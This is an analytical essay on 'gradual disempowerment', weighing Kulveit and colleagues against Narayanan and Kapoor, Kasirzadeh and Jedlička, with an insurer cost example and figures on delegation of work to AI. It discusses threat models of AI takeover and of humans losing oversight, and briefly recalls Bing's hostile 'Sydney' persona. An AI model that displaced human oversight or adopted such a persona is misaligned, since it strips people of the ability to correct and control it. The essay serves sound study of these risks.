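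Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about the starting point. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that when people automate a task, its price falls and human work moves to tasks that machines can't yet do. They expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to running machines. They cite the sociologist Karen Levy's account of truck drivers, who also inspect the truck, guard the cargo, make repairs and deal with customers, and so would still have work if motorway driving were automated.

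This has been a good guide to every technology so far. Whether it holds for AI depends on whether there will always be enough valuable tasks that people do better or more cheaply than AI, and neither side can show that yet. Rising wages would not settle the question. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages grow at first and then collapse before AI can do every task. That may be how it would happen, but it means that years of rising wages would be only weak evidence against the theory, which makes the theory hard to test in time to be useful.

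### When the state no longer needs its citizens

Governments have educated children and extended political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and became democracies about two generations later. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI did most of the work, a government would have less reason to invest in education.

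A government that used AI for security would also have less reason to fear its police. Today a government can't antagonise its security forces too much, because officers can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising. AI systems that watched the population and controlled weapons might not do either, and they could help officials stop a protest before it grew. Politicians could also keep passing laws that some AI systems drafted and others interpreted, until citizens needed an AI to find out what the rules were.

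The best evidence here comes from rentier states, countries that live on income such as oil revenue and depend little on taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use, applies this evidence to AI and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is false of Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for extensive public services. But their citizens have much less say over their governments than citizens of most rich countries do, so these cases are better evidence that people can lose influence than that they will become poor.

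Norway is a problem for the comparison because it has earned enormous sums from oil and remained a democracy. This is probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil. So institutions built beforehand can last and help keep a government responsive, even when it depends less on its citizens. But Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and run the government, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about a state that would need its citizens for none of these.

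### When machines make the culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, habits, art and media. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to die out with them. AI could write stories, recommend them and respond to them without people involved, which would remove this limit. It could also produce and test propaganda much faster than societies learn to recognise it.

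People might not feel they were losing anything. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible result to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Artists from these cultures have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but the cultures have little influence on the states around them. Endlessly patient AI companions could likewise please their users while leaving those users with less influence over one another.

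The evidence here is thin. One example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Companies trained later models on text that included news stories and posts about Sydney, and some unrelated models, including one from Meta, would take on a similar character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, as Kulveit and colleagues say. The case does show that a cultural pattern can persist partly because it is easy for machines to reproduce, but one odd chatbot falls far short of a culture that no longer needs people.

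### Why the three may not protect one another

If the economy stopped serving people, the government could tax AI companies and pay every adult, say, $30,000 a year. That would solve the problem of income, but the government would no longer rely on its citizens' taxes and they would rely on its payments, so it could ignore them more easily. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would now depend on the state to treat them well when it had least reason to.

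People could also lose influence over culture. A government that regulated AI-made media to protect people from manipulation would gain power over what they could read. Companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising to make regulation less likely, as tobacco companies did for decades.

Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on AI systems owning assets. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them, and a country that gives up the benefits of AI may fall behind one that doesn't. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this gradual loss of human influence.

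Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks they reach this conclusion by leaving out half of the evidence. In their scenario, every feedback loop makes matters worse. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička argues that people also react to what they see happening, in ways that can slow or reverse a trend. He makes the same criticism of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has a different account of how small harms could add up.

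### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, which results from many individually minor emissions.

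Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have taken over household devices and used them to attack power grids, and small laboratories have used AI to make more dangerous pathogens. Governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Any one of these problems might be manageable alone, but each makes the others harder to deal with, so she calls the combination a "perfect storm".

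Society breaks down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, while in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario it might run very smoothly with people having little say. Kasirzadeh's scenario also includes many people who do harm on purpose, so some defences against criminals and terrorists would help. Better software security, for example, would make the attacks on power grids less likely, but it wouldn't stop a company from legally replacing its staff with AI.

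Narayanan and Kapoor say their priorities roughly match those of the accumulative view, except that Kasirzadeh relies heavily on attackers, while they worry about "the current path of capitalism". They list job losses, inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding among the likely harms, and consider these far more important than a rogue AI if AI is a normal technology. They call these harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential, so their dispute with Kulveit and colleagues is mostly about how far the harms could go and whether people could undo them.

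### Two insurers and a human reviewer

Competition makes the process hard to stop. In a simple example, two insurers, Ash and Birch, use the same AI to decide claims. The AI costs $1 a claim and gets 2% of claims wrong. Each wrong decision costs the insurer an average of $200 in appeals and refunds. At Ash, a person paid $36 an hour spends 15 minutes reviewing each decision and catches half the mistakes. Birch has stopped reviewing decisions.

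For each claim, Ash pays $1 for the AI, $9 for the reviewer and $2 for the remaining mistakes, a total of $12. Birch has no reviewer and pays $1 for the AI and $4 for mistakes, a total of $5. Birch can charge its customers less, and Ash will lose business unless it also stops using a reviewer.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the law should make companies pay for the harm they cause. If each wrong decision cost the insurer $2,000, Ash would pay $30 a claim and Birch $41, so Ash, the careful company, would win. But if the AI improved and got only 0.5% of claims wrong, Ash's reviewers would still cost $9 a claim and would prevent only $5 worth of mistakes per claim.

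| Cost of a wrong decision | AI's error rate | Ash, with review | Birch, without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2% | $12 | $5 |
| $2,000 | 2% | $30 | $41 |
| $2,000 | 0.5% | $15 | $11 |

Liability gives a company a reason to keep people involved only while the mistakes they prevent would cost it more than employing them. Birch owes nothing when it loses staff who know how to judge a claim, or when nobody at the company discusses what a fair decision would be, because customers who get correct decisions at a lower price have nothing to sue over.

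Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They write that when a person has to approve every action, that person usually ends up as a "rubber stamp", or else a less safe competitor wins. Ash could reduce its reviewers to rubber stamps by cutting each review to one minute. Each review would then cost 60 cents and catch very little, but Ash could still advertise that a person approves every claim.

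They recommend cheaper kinds of oversight instead, such as audits and monitoring. Suppose Ash reviews a random 5% of claims. With the improved AI, each claim then costs Ash $11.20, only 20 cents more than it costs Birch. A competitor could hardly drive Ash out of business over 20 cents, and if the AI got worse, Ash would probably see it in the sample. This is a good answer to the worry that competition destroys all human control. But although Ash can use a sample to check whether the AI is applying the company's rules, it may gradually lose the people who know enough to question those rules, since it now needs only a twentieth as many reviewers.

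*Gradual disempowerment*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes where this could lead in a scenario where no AI disobeys anyone. Early adopters do well and their competitors copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. Officials find that they don't understand the systems running public services well enough to change them.

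### Why arming people with AI may not help

Having an equally good AI of their own would help people against a rogue AI. But Ash already has the same AI as Birch, and this doesn't protect its reviewers. Giving both companies a better AI makes the reviewers' position worse, because it leaves fewer mistakes that they can catch.

Every step in the example is voluntary, and nobody in it is an enemy. Birch's customers want lower premiums, and Ash's managers want the company to survive. This harms the reviewers and also the public, which loses a little of its influence over how insurance works. No single decision takes away enough influence to make anyone fight it.

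Narayanan and Kapoor's policy of spreading AI widely would still help reduce the risk that a few companies or officials end up controlling everything. It would do less about competitive pressure, because a thousand small insurers would face the same pressure as two large ones and would probably have less room to resist it.

A law that applied to everyone would work better. If regulators required a person to review every claim, Birch couldn't undercut Ash, and customers would pay about $4 more per claim with the improved AI. Societies already pay for human involvement that they value for its own sake. Juries, for example, are slow and expensive, but few people propose replacing them with something cheaper. The earlier races to cut corners on safety in mines and garment factories also ended once regulation applied to all the competitors.

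Kulveit and colleagues have two answers. The first is that workers won those safety laws in countries that needed workers, so the laws are evidence about the kind of state Kulveit and colleagues fear losing. The second is that a national law can't bind foreign competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that carelessness with AI mostly hurts the country that allows it, as with nuclear power, so countries have little reason to race. That is plausible for accidents but less so for gradual disempowerment, because a country that handed more decisions to AI might grow faster and suffer no accidents. The pressure to do so is probably weaker in insurance, where a government can keep foreign companies out, than in defense, where it can't keep out a foreign army by law. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

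### Whether people would push back

Jedlička's main objection is that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the people whose jobs are now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

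He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its tradition of regulation and worker protection, might cope with the shock better than the United States, and China's government might keep tighter control of both AI and the public's view of it. To be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, a loss of influence would have to happen under all of these systems.

His examples support him only in part. He concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and mechanization went ahead. The writers did better, since their union won limits on how studios could use AI. But their strike hurt the studios because the studios still needed writers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, strikes will work best while employers still need the strikers and less well each year after that. This is a reason to bargain early, but it doesn't show that bargaining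 must fail.

Jedlička doesn't think resistance would make the future peaceful, either. He imagines a bloc of people whose jobs and investments depend on AI opposing a bloc who have lost their work to it. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social upheaval caused by people's expectations of very advanced AI, which could happen before such AI exists. If he is right, people are less likely to lose influence quietly, but conflict among them is more likely.

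### Loyal advisers

People might also get help from AI itself. 80,000 Hours lists this among the objections to its own concern, since advanced AI could help people deal with this danger if they avoid the others. An honest AI adviser could notice that a city no longer had anyone who could run its water system. It could explain a 900-page bill to a voter, or negotiate with a bank for a customer who would otherwise have accepted the first offer. Kulveit and colleagues similarly recommend AI delegates that would argue for people's interests while keeping up with their competitors.

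But an adviser loyal to Ash would probably tell it to drop its reviewers, and that advice would be honest and, for Ash, correct. People who each get good advice can still end up with a result none of them wanted, just as drivers with excellent navigation can end up in the same traffic jam. Advisers would be more useful if they helped the insurers, their customers and the regulators reach an agreement that bound all of them. This seems the most promising use of loyal AI, and Kulveit and colleagues want research on tools for forecasting and collective bargaining, but nobody has shown that it works at the scale of an industry.

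Relying on an adviser is also a form of delegation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, sensibly treats deferring to an AI as a problem only if it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or with judgments that don't reflect their own values. A voter who takes all her political views from an AI would lose more than a patient who follows its advice about a rash, even if she were happy with those views. The study predicts that people will compete against teams of people and AI before they compete against AI alone, so for some years the pressure may be to use AI rather than to give way to it.

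### Votes and property

People who did little of the work would still have their legal rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, responds to the worry about gradual disempowerment by saying that "Humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI." It also suggests taxing the wealth that AI creates and redistributing it, especially to people who lose their jobs. If people own the AI companies, directly or through the state, they could live well on the proceeds and vote on how to use them.

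*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could keep their voting rights and formal authority while AI made the real decisions. Each time officials bypass human judgment, the institution gets worse at exercising it, until nobody has the expertise or standing to challenge what the AI decides. Offices have kept formal authority after losing real power before. The British monarch still has to approve every Act of Parliament, but no monarch has refused since 1708.

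We need a test of whether voters still have power, or else any working democracy could be a sham that nobody can detect. One test is whether policy follows the voters when they disagree with AI systems. Suppose a party campaigns to make an AI-run benefits office more generous, and wins. If payments go up the next year, voters still have power, however much of the work AI does. If three governments in a row promise the increase and payments never change because nobody can safely alter the system, voters have lost that power.

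Owning property may not preserve people's influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which owned most of the country's wealth at the start of the Industrial Revolution and lost power to entrepreneurs whose fortunes grew faster. Many of the landowners' families stayed rich for generations, so the example is better evidence for relative than for absolute disempowerment. Their continued wealth also depended on old property rights holding in the new economy, which they mostly did in England.

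### When a loss becomes permanent

To count as an existential catastrophe, gradual disempowerment would have to be permanent. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, this means that surviving people must lose both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of getting it back. Dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control isn't enough. They add that a failure to recover by a particular date would not prove that recovery was impossible.

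This is a demanding test, and it favours Narayanan and Kapoor. The Industrial Revolution brought harsh conditions, exploitation and inequality, but also movements that fought them. People have recovered from a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI would erode the usual means of recovery. In the nineteenth century, workers could stop a factory by walking out, and soldiers could refuse to fire on them. This is a reason recovery might be harder, but it doesn't show that recovery would be impossible. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss could be irreversible, but give no probability. 80,000 Hours, which recommends working on the problem as a career, describes itself as very uncertain about how likely it is.

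80,000 Hours notes that some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia, with happy people in a society that benevolent AI runs well. Some readers will think this a catastrophe and others a good outcome, but everyone should agree that it would be worse if people had arrived there by accident and couldn't reverse it.

For any particular job, we can ask whether people could take it back. Chin and colleagues point out that control has levels, and that losing a lower level need not mean losing a higher one. A mayor who doesn't know how the traffic lights work still controls transport if she can order the city to favour buses and the order is carried out. She would lose that control if the lights did not respond to the order, or if the city had no engineers left and the supplier refused to make the change. At Ash, the managers have the legal right to bring back human review, but each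 year they wait, fewer people know how to do the job, and the price gap with Birch remains.

### What people had handed over by 2026

People who hand a task to an AI keep authority over it if they decide what the work is for, can reject the result and can take the job back. They hand over authority when the AI's decision takes effect and nobody is in a practical position to reject it. Gradual disempowerment requires people to hand over authority, but most of the available figures measure how many tasks they hand over.

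AI companies have handed over the most work to AI. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared software in May 2026. In September it added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports US Census Bureau data on whether firms use AI at all.

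| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | More than 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Companies with revenue above $1 billion that are scaling up agents | 27% (a year earlier) | 40% (2026) |
| US firms that use AI | 18% (eight months earlier) | 22% (2026) |

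The figure for code measures who did the task of writing it, not who decided what to build or how carefully anyone checked it. Anthropic's 26% is closer to a measure of authority, since leading a piece of research presumably includes choosing what to try next. But the number is rough, because people supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. The McKinsey and Census figures measure authority even less well. A firm can answer yes to the Census Bureau whether it uses AI to tidy up its emails or lets AI run its warehouse.

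AI systems that are given tasks can gain authority without anyone deciding to give it to them. Suppose a team of engineers has 40 hours a week to review code and receives 80 changes, so each change gets half an hour. If AI agents start sending 400 changes a week and the team doesn't grow, each change gets six minutes. The engineers still have the same right to reject a change, but they are much less able to tell when they should. The company could hire more reviewers, have AI check the routine changes, or accept fewer changes. Judging how much authority the engineers still have requires knowing which of these it chose.

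Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would spread over decades, because people and organisations have to change how they work before a technology is much use to them. They cited a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so seldom that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electric power took nearly 40 years to do much for factory productivity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around it.

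The figures for ordinary firms are compatible with this. Adoption rose four percentage points in eight months, or about six points a year. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI in a little under five years, many of them lightly. Large companies are adopting agents faster, but, as the history of electric factories would suggest, only 37% of the companies in McKinsey's survey reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as the year before or lower.

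Anthropic's figures show fast delegation to AI by any standard. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that they tell us little about hospitals and courts, because Anthropic is full of AI experts working on software they can test at once. Their prediction was firmest for tasks where mistakes are dangerous. But they also name the adoption rate as a key thing to watch, because regulators might act too late if AI spread very fast. Fast delegation at AI companies would be worrying even if it happened in no other industry, because these companies write some of the software that limits and monitors AI.

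Measuring authority directly would give better evidence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Companies could also publish how often their reviewers reject what an AI proposes and how long they spend on each decision. A company could also switch its AI off for a day to see whether its staff can still do the work.
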